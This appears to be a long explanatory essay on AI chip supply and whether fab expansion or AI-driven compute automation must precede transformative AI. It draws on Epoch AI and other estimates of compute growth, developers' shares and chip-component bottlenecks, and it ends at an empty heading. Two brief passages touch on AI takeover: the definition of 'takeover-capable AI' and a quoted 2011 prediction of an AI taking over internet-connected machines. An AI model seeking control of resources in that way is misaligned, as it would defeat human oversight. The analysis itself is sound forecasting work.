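# Chip supply and the timing of transformative AI: must automated chip production come first?

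## The question, the terms and how an AI chip is made

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasts of when it might arrive usually give a lot of weight to compute, the computing power available for training and running AI. Compute comes from specialised chips. A handful of companies make nearly all of these chips, in factories called fabs that take years to build.

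Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have increased their compute quickly, partly by using chips and fab capacity that used to serve other customers. Once that capacity runs out, more compute will require more fabs, and people disagree about how this affects the timing of transformative AI. Some expect it to arrive on roughly the hardware that exists now, because better software keeps getting more out of the same chips. Others think the world must first make many times more chips than it does now, and perhaps that AI will have to help make them.

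### Expansion and automation

That disagreement involves two questions, which people often mix up. The expansion question is whether chip production must grow greatly before transformative AI can arrive. The automation question is whether AI itself must cause that growth.

A yes to the automation question implies a yes to the expansion question, but the reverse is not true. Investors and governments could pay for many more fabs, and people could build them, before any AI could help. So even if transformative AI needs ten times as many chips, AI may not have to make them. And even if AI cannot yet speed up fab construction, the extra fabs may not be needed.

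Compute automation means AI and robots doing much of the work of designing and making chips, so that output grows far faster than people alone could manage. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen, who posed the automation question on an online forum, use a wider notion called "massive compute automation". They define it as a rise in chip production to more than ten times its long-run trend, caused either by AI systems working directly on the chip supply chain or by AI earning enough money to pay for the new capacity. They exclude fabs that switch from phone chips to AI chips and fabs that investors fund because AI looks promising. In practice, the same fabs would draw on speculative investment, AI earnings and AI labour, so Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether the earnings and labour would have been enough without the speculative investment. A tenfold boom funded by speculators would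 therefore settle the expansion question but leave the automation question open.

An increase in chip output counts as massive compute automation only if it is above trend. If output normally doubled every year, the world would make sixteen times as many chips in four years as it does today, and none of that increase would count. Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a great expansion has happened, because one measures from today's output and the other from the trend line.

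Greenblatt and Mallen also consider a different milestone, takeover-capable AI. They define this as AI that would have more than a 25 per cent chance of winning control of most resources, alone or with human allies, if nobody else had powerful AI. An AI could conceivably transform the economy without meeting that threshold, so their conclusions may not apply directly to transformative AI.

### From wafer to data centre

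Much of the argument depends on which part of chip-making is scarce. To understand this, it helps to follow how a single chip is made, in this case the B300, a recent AI chip from Nvidia.

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia dominates this step. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, put its share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 per cent in about 2024, excluding the chips that Google designs for its own data centres and does not sell. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Engineers design each chip for one manufacturing process, or node, using specifications from the fab, and send back files describing the circuit's physical layout. The most advanced nodes in volume use are called leading-edge nodes. For AI these are mainly the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre families (N5 and N3) of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, with its newer 2-nanometre process (N2) following.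 The B300 is made on a process in the N5 family.

TSMC then makes the logic, the part of the chip that calculates. It begins with a wafer, a very pure disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, wash away part of the coating and etch the material underneath. They repeat this layer after layer, taking hundreds of steps to form the transistors and then the metal that connects them. The finest layers need an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes in commercial volume.

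Machines already do almost all of this work. People supervise, maintain the equipment and look for efficiencies, as Grunewald and Phenicie describe. Compute automation would therefore have to change chip design, the building of fabs and tools, or the slow work of improving a process, rather than the handling of wafers.

*AI chip supply chain constraints*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced-node fabrication at roughly 90 per cent. Each finished wafer holds dozens of usable AI dies, the small rectangles that become chips, along with many that fail. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components, 50 to 85 per cent of dies at advanced nodes typically pass their tests, and large dies fail more often than small ones.

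A logic die is of little use without memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips, connected vertically through the silicon, that supplies data fast enough to keep the logic busy. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM.

TSMC joins the logic die and the memory stacks with an advanced packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). They sit side by side on an interposer, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes as a thin silicon layer of dense, short wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. A package that fails also wastes its working logic die and memory, so packaging failures raise demand for everything upstream.

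After testing at extreme temperatures and voltages, the finished chip goes onto a circuit board, which goes into a server and then a rack in a data centre. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of the server assembly. Epoch AI's component estimates don't cover this stage, and its *FAQ* on the data lists what they exclude, including network switches, cooling, power delivery and the building itself. Any of these can delay the use of a chip that TSMC delivered on time.

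Epoch AI's analysis of supply constraints puts logic production roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging roughly 8 weeks before. A chip that ships at the end of December therefore had its logic made around the second week of September and entered packaging in early November, and its memory had to be on hand by then. The *Methodology* assumes a shorter lag for logic of 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, and the *FAQ* gives 12. Some of the difference may arise because the 10-week figure counts from when the wafer was finished, not when work on it began.

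Either way, the lag applies to a production line that is already running. Lead time is the time from the decision to add capacity to usable output. A developer who orders more chips waits for the lag if the fab has spare capacity, but if a new fab must be built, the wait is the lead time, which is years.

### Counting chips

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is misleading. The usual unit of compute is therefore the H100-equivalent (H100e), the processing speed of one Nvidia H100, which was the company's most advanced chip in 2024. A chip three times as fast counts as three H100e.

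H100e measures only speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a B300 has 288, but the ratio of their memory need not match the ratio of their speeds. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes more generally that two AI chips can place very different demands on memory, packaging and logic. A forecast in H100e therefore does not translate directly into the number of wafers or memory stacks required.

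It also matters whether a figure refers to the stock of chips, meaning all those in working order, or to a year's production. If K is the stock at the start of a year, d the share of those chips that owners retire during the year and F the year's production, then the stock at the end is (1 − d)K + F. For the stock to grow by the same factor every year, production has to grow by that factor too.

Nvidia's H100 shipments show how closely the two are linked. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, three times as many as in 2023. If the 2023 shipments are counted as one unit, the stock at the end of 2024 was about four units, ignoring retirements and the few chips from before 2023. Three of those four units were less than a year old. If shipments had then stayed flat at three units a year, the stock would have grown to seven units after one year and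 ten after two, increases of 75 per cent and then 43 per cent. If shipments had tripled again, the stock would have reached thirteen units after one year.

If production stays flat, the stock of chips still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year. "Existing hardware" can therefore mean either the chips now in data centres or the fabs now standing, which will keep making chips for years and multiply today's stock even if no new fabs are built. Claiming that transformative AI is possible with today's chips is much bolder than claiming that it is possible with the chips today's fabs will make.

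### Hardware overhang, old and new

"Hardware overhang" now usually means the reserve of computing power that AI can use without new fabs, but it used to mean something else.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses an argument made by several AI researchers. They argued that computers more powerful than the human brain would be cheap within a few decades, and that somebody would probably write software of human-level ability within two decades after that. Human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics objected that people could have fast enough computers and still not know how to write the software.

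In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the pair's talk, Sandberg (2010) conceded much to those critics. He noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable leap in machine intelligence. He suspected that the necessary insights have to come one after another, so 10,000 researchers working for a year probably cannot beat 1,000 working for ten.

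The argument then has two cases. If hardware is the scarce input, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little capacity left for extra copies, and further progress will require more hardware. If software is scarce, hardware will keep improving long after it exceeds what a human-level AI needs, so whoever finds the right program can immediately run many copies of it or run it much faster. "Hardware overhang" originally meant this spare capacity. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that AI would arrive either early and fairly gradually or late and abruptly.

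The idea spread in that form. A blog post, *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), quotes one advocate's prediction that the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, with an internet full of other machines to take over. Nick Bostrom used the concept in *Superintelligence* (2014) to discuss how quickly an AI might go from human-level ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defined it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. It contrasts this with a situation in which the first powerful AI is very expensive and therefore rare for a while.

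Bostrom's critics doubted that such a reserve would build up. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that any promising AI would already be running near the limit of available hardware, because researchers would be unlikely to pass up that much money. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of the relevant chapter, thought that any hardware overhang was a one-off and had probably been used up already.

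Events have favoured the critics on this point. Developers bought hardware without waiting for perfect software. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10,000 Nvidia chips to train GPT-3, which it released in 2020. They also cite a reported 25,000 chips of a newer model for GPT-4 in 2023, and plans for a machine with 400,000 chips of a still later generation. This looks like the scenario in which hardware is scarce, one of the two that Shulman and Sandberg describe.

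Hardware overhang now means chips and chip-making capacity that already exist and that companies could turn to advanced AI without building new factories. Most of it is in the fabs. Greenblatt and Mallen use the term in roughly this way, to cover existing chip production and production that could switch from other uses. For example, a line that makes phone processors can make AI dies if an AI chip designer outbids the phone company. There is room for such bidding in logic, where AI took only about a tenth of leading-edge output in 2025, but hardly any in memory or packaging. Companies would draw on this overhang gradually, as they buy capacity, whereas a software discovery would have released the overhang in the older sense all at once.

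The older sense is still used in arguments against pausing AI development. People who make these arguments worry that compute will keep getting cheaper during a pause, as a reader of the AI Impacts blog remarked, and that developers could then leap ahead when the pause ends.

### Three orders of events

Whether automated chip production or transformative AI came first would not by itself show whether one was necessary for the other. Transformative AI could arrive after the number of fabs had grown, yet might have been possible without the added fabs. The order is still easier to observe than the necessity, and there are three possible orders.

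Transformative AI could come before automated chip production, using the chips and fabs that exist at the time. Most of the progress would then have to come from better software, possibly through a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI algorithms and so produces better AI on the same chips. Any great expansion of chip production would come afterwards, with the help of transformative AI.

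Alternatively, chip supply might have to expand greatly before transformative AI can arrive. Investors might pay for the expansion in the hope of later profits, or AI's own earnings and labour might bring it about.

The two could also develop together. AI that falls short of transformative would speed up chip-making somewhat, and the extra chips would make the next AI more capable. Transformative AI would then arrive with the expansion of chip production well under way but many of the new fabs still unfinished.

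## Where the growth in AI compute comes from, and which sources can run out

How soon AI needs new fabs depends on where the growth in compute has come from so far. Better chip designs can keep adding compute for years. But part of the growth came from devoting a larger share of existing wafer output to AI chips, and from a few developers getting a larger share of those chips. Neither share can exceed 100 per cent, so growth from these two sources has to end.

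### The factors behind the growth

The computing power of all the AI chips made in a year is the product of four quantities:

AI compute produced = wafers made × AI's share of those wafers × working chip area per wafer × performance per unit of area

Because the quantities multiply, so do their growth factors. If, in a hypothetical year, fabs make 10 per cent more wafers, AI's share of them rises by 50 per cent, and performance per unit of area improves by 40 per cent, output grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.5 × 1.4, or about 2.3. Once every wafer goes to AI, its share can't rise further, so the 1.5 becomes 1 and the same progress in fabs and design increases output by a factor of only 1.54.

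AI used about a tenth of leading-edge logic wafers in 2025, so its share can rise about tenfold at most, and by less if phones and other products still need some. The working area per wafer is also limited, because the wafer's size is fixed and at best every die on it works. Usually 50 to 85 per cent of dies work. Reaching 100 per cent would double the output of a fab that started at 50 per cent, but add less than a fifth to that of a fab that started at 85 per cent. The number of wafers and the performance per unit of area have no such limit, but more wafers eventually require more fabs, and better performance requires new designs and processes.

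The identity covers only logic. Memory and packaging have their own versions of it, and the scarcest of the three limits the number of finished chips.

A single developer's compute equals the world's stock of compute multiplied by the developer's share of it, so its compute can grow faster than the world's stock for as long as that share keeps rising.

An AI company can also train a larger model without new hardware by moving chips from serving customers to training, though serving customers helps pay for the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Longer training runs also add compute without new hardware. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI breakdown in which longer runs alone multiplied the training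 compute of frontier models by about 1.5 each year from 2018. That can't continue for long either, since a run that lasted several years would finish on old chips with outdated methods.

### How fast compute has grown

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled during the year. The compute added in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

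These figures are consistent. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e, it was about 6.7 million a year earlier, and companies sold about 13.3 million during 2025. Sales grew 2.7-fold that year, so companies sold about 4.9 million in 2024. The stock grew faster than sales because it started 2025 at only half the size of that year's sales. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and its growth rate will gradually approach that of sales.

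More recent measurements are close to this. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the compute added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold, as buyers rushed to get the new H100 after ChatGPT appeared. Some signs point to further slowing since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November reported that the whole stock of compute had grown 2.6-fold over a year.

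Compute is still growing very quickly, but more slowly than the averages people often quote. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. For Nvidia chips alone, Epoch AI's *NVIDIA chip production* puts it at 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The current pace is closer to that longer-term average than to the pace during the surge.

The quarterly table in *AI chip production* shows that all of the growth in the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips between the third quarter of 2023 and the same quarter of 2024 came from making more chips. Nvidia sold about 400,000 AI chips in the first of those quarters and about 1.07 million in the second, 2.7 times as many, but their combined computing power was only 2.4 times as high. The average chip had become slightly slower because about a quarter of the 2024 chips were H20s, a weaker model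 that Nvidia made for China under American export rules.

Newer designs have contributed more since. According to the Epoch AI insights, shipments of Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU, rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100e, so each chip was about 1.2 times as powerful on average. Over a longer period, the number of chips and the performance per chip have contributed about equally, at least in the largest machines. Heffernan cites *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, which found that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each rising about 1.6-fold.

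A faster chip does not always mean more computing per wafer, though. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, puts two large logic dies in a package where the H100 has one. Much of the gain per chip therefore came from using more silicon and belongs under wafers in the identity.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100e from the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform. Most of its estimates have 90 per cent ranges that extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The larger problem is that H100e leaves out memory and the links between chips. Both matter a great deal to an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself and keeps a lot of text in memory.

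Epoch AI therefore built a second index for agentic inference, or running models for such agents. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once, assuming each has 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same period. One Nvidia GB300 had eight times the capacity of an H200, a chip from the previous generation.

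That would make compute growth look much stronger, but part of the jump won't recur. The estimated gain from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform is only about 2.2-fold. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is already below the 4.6-fold growth of the stock. Some of the gain also comes from calculating with fewer bits per number. Engineers can go from 8 bits to 4 and then to 2, but there is little room for further cuts after that. The index is also theoretical. In a test with one large model, Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

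### Sold chips and running chips

A sold chip may still be in a warehouse, or in a server waiting for a building with electricity. Epoch AI's count of 20 million H100e covers chips that are ready to install. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said "within weeks". But Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chip, well before the cloud company receives it.

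When the stock of chips is growing quickly, even a short delay between sale and installation means that many chips are not yet in use. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and installation takes L years, the share of all chips ever sold that are running is 1 ÷ g^L. With threefold growth, about 76 per cent are running if the delay is one quarter, and 58 per cent if it is two. Epoch AI gets similar results by counting back through actual sales, with about 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 for a one-quarter delay and about 12 million for a two-quarter delay.

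Chip retirements matter much less. Epoch AI ignores them, reasoning that most chips are too new to have worn out and that old ones add little to the total.

Faster installation is thus another source of growth that can run out. Cutting the delay from two quarters to one would have raised running compute by a third without any extra chips, but a company can only do that once. Shortages of power and buildings may also lengthen the delay. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying he lacks "warm shells to plug into", meaning data-centre buildings with power and cooling ready for chips.

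### How far developers can raise their share

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published the electrical capacity of its data centres over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e. Over the two years, compute grew about 17-fold and power about 9.5-fold, so most of the increase came from running more hardware, and the rest came from chips that do more per watt.

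In 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold while the world's stock tripled, so its share of all compute sold rose from about 6 to 9 per cent. If its share had not changed, OpenAI would have ended the year with about 1.16 million H100e, a third less than it had.

The other four developers' compute is harder to measure. Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.58 million H100e for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for xAI. The range for DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI's total is also uncertain. It would be up to 30 per cent lower if the company's power figures covered whole buildings and not just the computing equipment, and perhaps 25 per cent higher if it included the Microsoft machines that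 serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is debatable whether to include those machines, and OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from that service since April 2026.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15 to 20 per cent of operating compute at the end of 2025. The later middle estimates imply 18 per cent if installation takes one quarter and 24 per cent if it takes two. The combined share of all five developers is 38 per cent with a one-quarter delay and about half with a two-quarter delay.

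To show how quickly AI companies could run out of room to increase their share of the world's compute, Epoch AI supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80 per cent within five.

The result is sensitive to the world's growth rate, which has since fallen below threefold. If developers keep quadrupling their compute while the world manages only 2.5-fold growth, their share rises by 60 per cent a year. The time to reach a given share is ln(target ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth), which gives the following:

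| Who, and starting share | World growth per year | Years to reach 80% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 15% | 3× | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 20% | 3× | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 20% | 2.5× | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| All five developers, 38% | 3× | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| All five developers, 38% | 2.5× | 1.6 | 2.1 |

In every row, the developers' own growth is fourfold, counted from the end of 2025. If chip production slows, developers who want to keep up their pace have to take a larger share each year to compensate, so they reach the limit, and a second slowdown, sooner.

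When they reach it, their compute keeps growing, but only as fast as the world's. That would be a large slowdown, from fourfold growth to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that to maintain fourfold growth after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year.

There are reasons to expect the limit to be well below 100 per cent. Meta uses many of its chips to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, which earns it a great deal of money. Google says that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Other companies run their own language models, or models for images, biology and robotics. Much of the capacity is also under long-term contract. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI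 and Anthropic must therefore mostly rent from firms that have other uses for the chips. If those uses took up 40 per cent of the world's compute, the pair in the second row of the table would hit the limit after 3.8 years instead of 5.6.

Developers can also take compute from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This increased Anthropic's compute but not the total held by frontier developers. A single leading developer's compute could therefore keep growing quickly for some time after growth in the total had slowed.

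The pair seem likely to keep gaining at least through 2026. Outside forecasters expect each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which Epoch AI estimates would mean about another fourfold increase in compute. OpenAI has told investors and partners less about later years, but its internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 would mean that its power grows more slowly, perhaps 2.5-fold a year.

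### Whether any hardware stands idle

All this assumes that existing chips are busy. If many were idle, developers could expand for a while without taking compute from other users. In his essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), Steve Newman argues that such easy gains were plentiful a few years ago and are now running short.

Newman writes that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Those chips do the same kind of arithmetic as AI, so AI could expand by using manufacturing capacity that others had already built. Newman counts text already stored in digital form and office work already done on computers as two more existing reserves that AI could draw on.

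Newman also writes that AI compute has increased a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. That probably overstates the growth in the hardware people had, which at 3.3-fold a year would have been less than 200-fold by the time he wrote. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 and leave out every earlier chip, so a count that starts there begins close to zero and exaggerates growth. Newman's argument doesn't depend on the larger number, because AI started with a tiny share of chip production and so had a lot of room to grow.

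His main evidence that the room is shrinking is the rental price of old chips. The rent on an H100, a four-year-old chip, would normally fall every year as better chips arrive, and for a while it did. By May 2026 it was rising because users wanted more computing than the new chips could supply. Anthropic and other providers were tightening usage limits at the same time.

Prices rose further after that. In August, *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, published by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), reported figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that the hourly rental price of an H100 had risen from just under $2 at the start of the year to nearly $3, and that of a B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. The cloud company Nebius then raised its list prices by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October, taking an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, according to Asianet Newsable's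 *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

It is clearer that chip rents have risen than by how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from another data company, Ornn, showing that by October H200 rents had risen 160 per cent since January and H100 rents 35 per cent. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which also draws on Ornn's data, gives 143 and 54 per cent. It also reports that H100 rents fell by as much as 23 per cent early in the year and began to recover only in May, whereas Epoch AI wrote that month that chip rents had already risen by about 30 per cent in 2026. Rental indices cover only the chips that come up for rent, and customers who signed fixed-price contracts two years ago pay less than the current rate.

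The H200 and the H100 have the same processing speed, and Epoch AI counts each as one H100e, but the H200 has more and faster memory. If the H200's rent really has risen so much more than the H100's, the shortage is partly of memory, which agents need in large amounts.

Rising chip rents are good evidence that few working chips stand idle, since an owner with spare ones could rent them out at a profit. But they are no evidence against chips sitting in boxes for lack of electricity, because a shortage of powered chips would also push rents up. They also provide little evidence about the machines that Google and Meta keep for their own products, since those never reach the rental market.

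Developers' demand for compute supports the same conclusion. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in April that frontier labs feared they had bought too little compute, only months after investors had worried about a glut. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* records that five of the largest buyers spent 118 per cent more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but Epoch AI's figures show no matching acceleration in new compute. This comparison is only suggestive, because some of that money pays for buildings and for chips that will arrive later.

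Newman expects the shortage to slow AI progress but not stop it, because companies are building new fabs and better algorithms get more out of each chip. In the meantime, a developer can get more compute by outbidding someone else for chips already running or for the wafers that will become new ones. The larger the share of the fabs' output that already goes to AI, the fewer wafers are left to bid away from other uses.

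## How much of the world's chip capacity AI already takes

In 2025 AI took nearly all of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about a tenth of its leading-edge logic. AI probably already takes more than half the capacity of TSMC's N3 process, to which most new AI chips are moving.

### Epoch AI's count for 2025

The best estimates of how much of each component went to the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) in 2025 come from a study by Epoch AI. The first version put their share at over 90 per cent of CoWoS packaging and of HBM (by value), but only about 12 per cent of logic wafers from the 3- and 5-nanometre families. The revised version puts it at about 87 per cent of packaging, 90 per cent of HBM and 10 per cent of logic wafers. In 2024, they took about 66 per cent of HBM and 7 per cent of logic wafers.

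Nobody publishes these shares, so Epoch AI estimates supply and demand separately and divides demand by supply. It estimates logic supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer (about $20,000 for 3-nanometre and $17,500 for 5-nanometre), then scaling up to include other manufacturers, which have about a tenth of capacity. It bases packaging supply on analysts' reports of TSMC's monthly capacity, and memory supply on the revenue of the companies that make HBM. For demand, it estimates how many of each chip the four designers made and multiplies by the logic, packaging and memory each chip needs.

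We can estimate the wafers, packaging and memory needed for one million Nvidia B300s, though some of the inputs are illustrative because Nvidia doesn't publish its yields. Each B300 has two logic dies, both close to 26 by 33 millimetres, the largest size a lithography machine can print in one piece. A wafer has room for about 60 dies, enough for 30 chips. If 70 per cent of the dies work and 92 per cent of the packages survive assembly, one wafer yields 30 × 0.7 × 0.92, or about 19 finished chips, so a million chips need about 52,000 wafers. If 15 packages fit on a packaging wafer and HBM costs $13 per gigabyte, the batch also needs about 72,000 packaging wafers and $4.1 billion of memory, after allowing for the same packaging losses.

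| Component | Needed for a million B300s | World supply in 2025 | Share of supply | B300s the whole supply could make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (3 and 5 nm) | 52,000 | 3.8 million | 1.4% | 74 million |
| Packaging wafers (CoWoS) | 72,000 | about 645,000 | 11% | 8.9 million |
| HBM | $4.1 billion | $35 billion | 12% | 8.6 million |

The supply column follows Epoch AI's estimates. Even if all the packaging wafers and HBM stacks in 2025 had gone into B300s, those chips would have used only about 12 per cent of the logic wafers. AI's small share of logic was therefore about as large as the supply of packaging and memory allowed, and does not mean that AI companies wanted no more.

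The first of two adjustments before the division is for timing, because much of the manufacturing capacity for a chip is used in the quarter before it is sold. Logic has a 10-week lag and a quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the logic wafers to the previous quarter and the rest to the current one. For packaging and memory, it assigns two-thirds to the previous quarter.

The second adjustment adds chips that designers made but hadn't sold. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. American export rules had also left it with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s in April 2025. All of these chips used wafers, packaging and memory, but a count based on sales would miss them.

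Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each input a range, picks a random value from each, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. The estimate is the median result, and the uncertainty range covers the middle 90 per cent of results. This range reflects uncertainty about prices and yields, but not mistakes in the model's structure, such as a wrong guess about what Nvidia's inventory consists of.

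Outside estimates are fairly close to Epoch AI's. TrendForce, a market research company, put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68 per cent in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 69 per cent. JP Morgan estimated that AMD used 52,000 packaging wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. But the analysts draw on many of the same company disclosures and industry rumours, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

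The estimate fell from 12 to 10 per cent between the two versions mainly because the second uses a larger figure for total supply. Both versions imply that the four designers used about 400,000 logic wafers. The first compares this with a supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers from September 2024 to August 2025, and the second with a supply of 3.8 million in calendar 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that the remaining 90 per cent of logic includes wafers for companies such as Apple and Qualcomm, as well as any unused capacity and errors in the model. It also includes some wafers for AI, because the study leaves out designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei.

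The tightest constraint shifted from packaging to HBM during 2025. The four designers used 99 per cent of packaging capacity in the first quarter, but TSMC expanded quickly and their share fell to about 84 per cent by the fourth, while their share of HBM rose to about 97 per cent. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, but the shift fits the fact that newer chips carry much more memory. American export controls had also cut Chinese purchases of HBM from December 2024, which gave other buyers a one-time increase in supply.

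### Why the share is so much higher on N3

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, gives much higher figures. It estimated in March that AI would take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027.

This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 10 per cent, because that estimate combines the 3-nanometre (N3) and 5-nanometre families. In 2025 most AI chips belonged to the 5-nanometre family, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations and Amazon's Trainium2, while Apple and other makers of phone and PC chips used most of the N3 capacity. In 2026 the main AI chip lines, including Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and the new versions of Google's TPU, are moving to N3 at about the same time.

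SemiAnalysis's figure also includes the ordinary processors (CPUs) that sit beside AI chips in a server and the chips that connect the servers, while Epoch AI counts only the AI chips. The broader definition is more useful for measuring slack, because a Rubin can't do much without CPUs and networking chips, which now compete for N3 wafers too.

A rough calculation puts the two on the same scale. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC made about 400,000 N3 wafers and 576,000 N5 wafers, a combined rate of 3.9 million a year. At that rate, 60 per cent of N3 would be 960,000 wafers a year. If AI also kept using about 400,000 N5 wafers a year, mostly for Blackwell, it would take about 35 per cent of combined N3 and N5 output. The broader definition explains part of the rise from 10 per cent, but most of it would be a real increase in one year.

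| Estimate | Wafers counted | Year | AI's share | Possible growth if AI took every wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 3 and 5 nm | 2025 | 10% | 10× |
| Rough combination | 3 and 5 nm | 2026 | 35% | 2.9× |
| Chiam and colleagues | N3 only | 2026 | just under 60% | 1.7× |
| Chiam and colleagues | N3 only | 2027 | 86% | 1.2× |

The last column is an upper limit for a fixed number of wafers, although TSMC is adding N3 capacity.

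The relevant row depends on how easily AI chips can use N5. Nvidia designed Rubin for N3, so it can't simply move the chip to an N5 line when N3 is full. It could keep making Blackwell on N5, and Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. TSMC can also convert some N5 capacity to N3. The slack is therefore between the N3 figure and the combined one, and closer to the N3 figure for a developer who wants the newest chips.

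### What TSMC's own figures show

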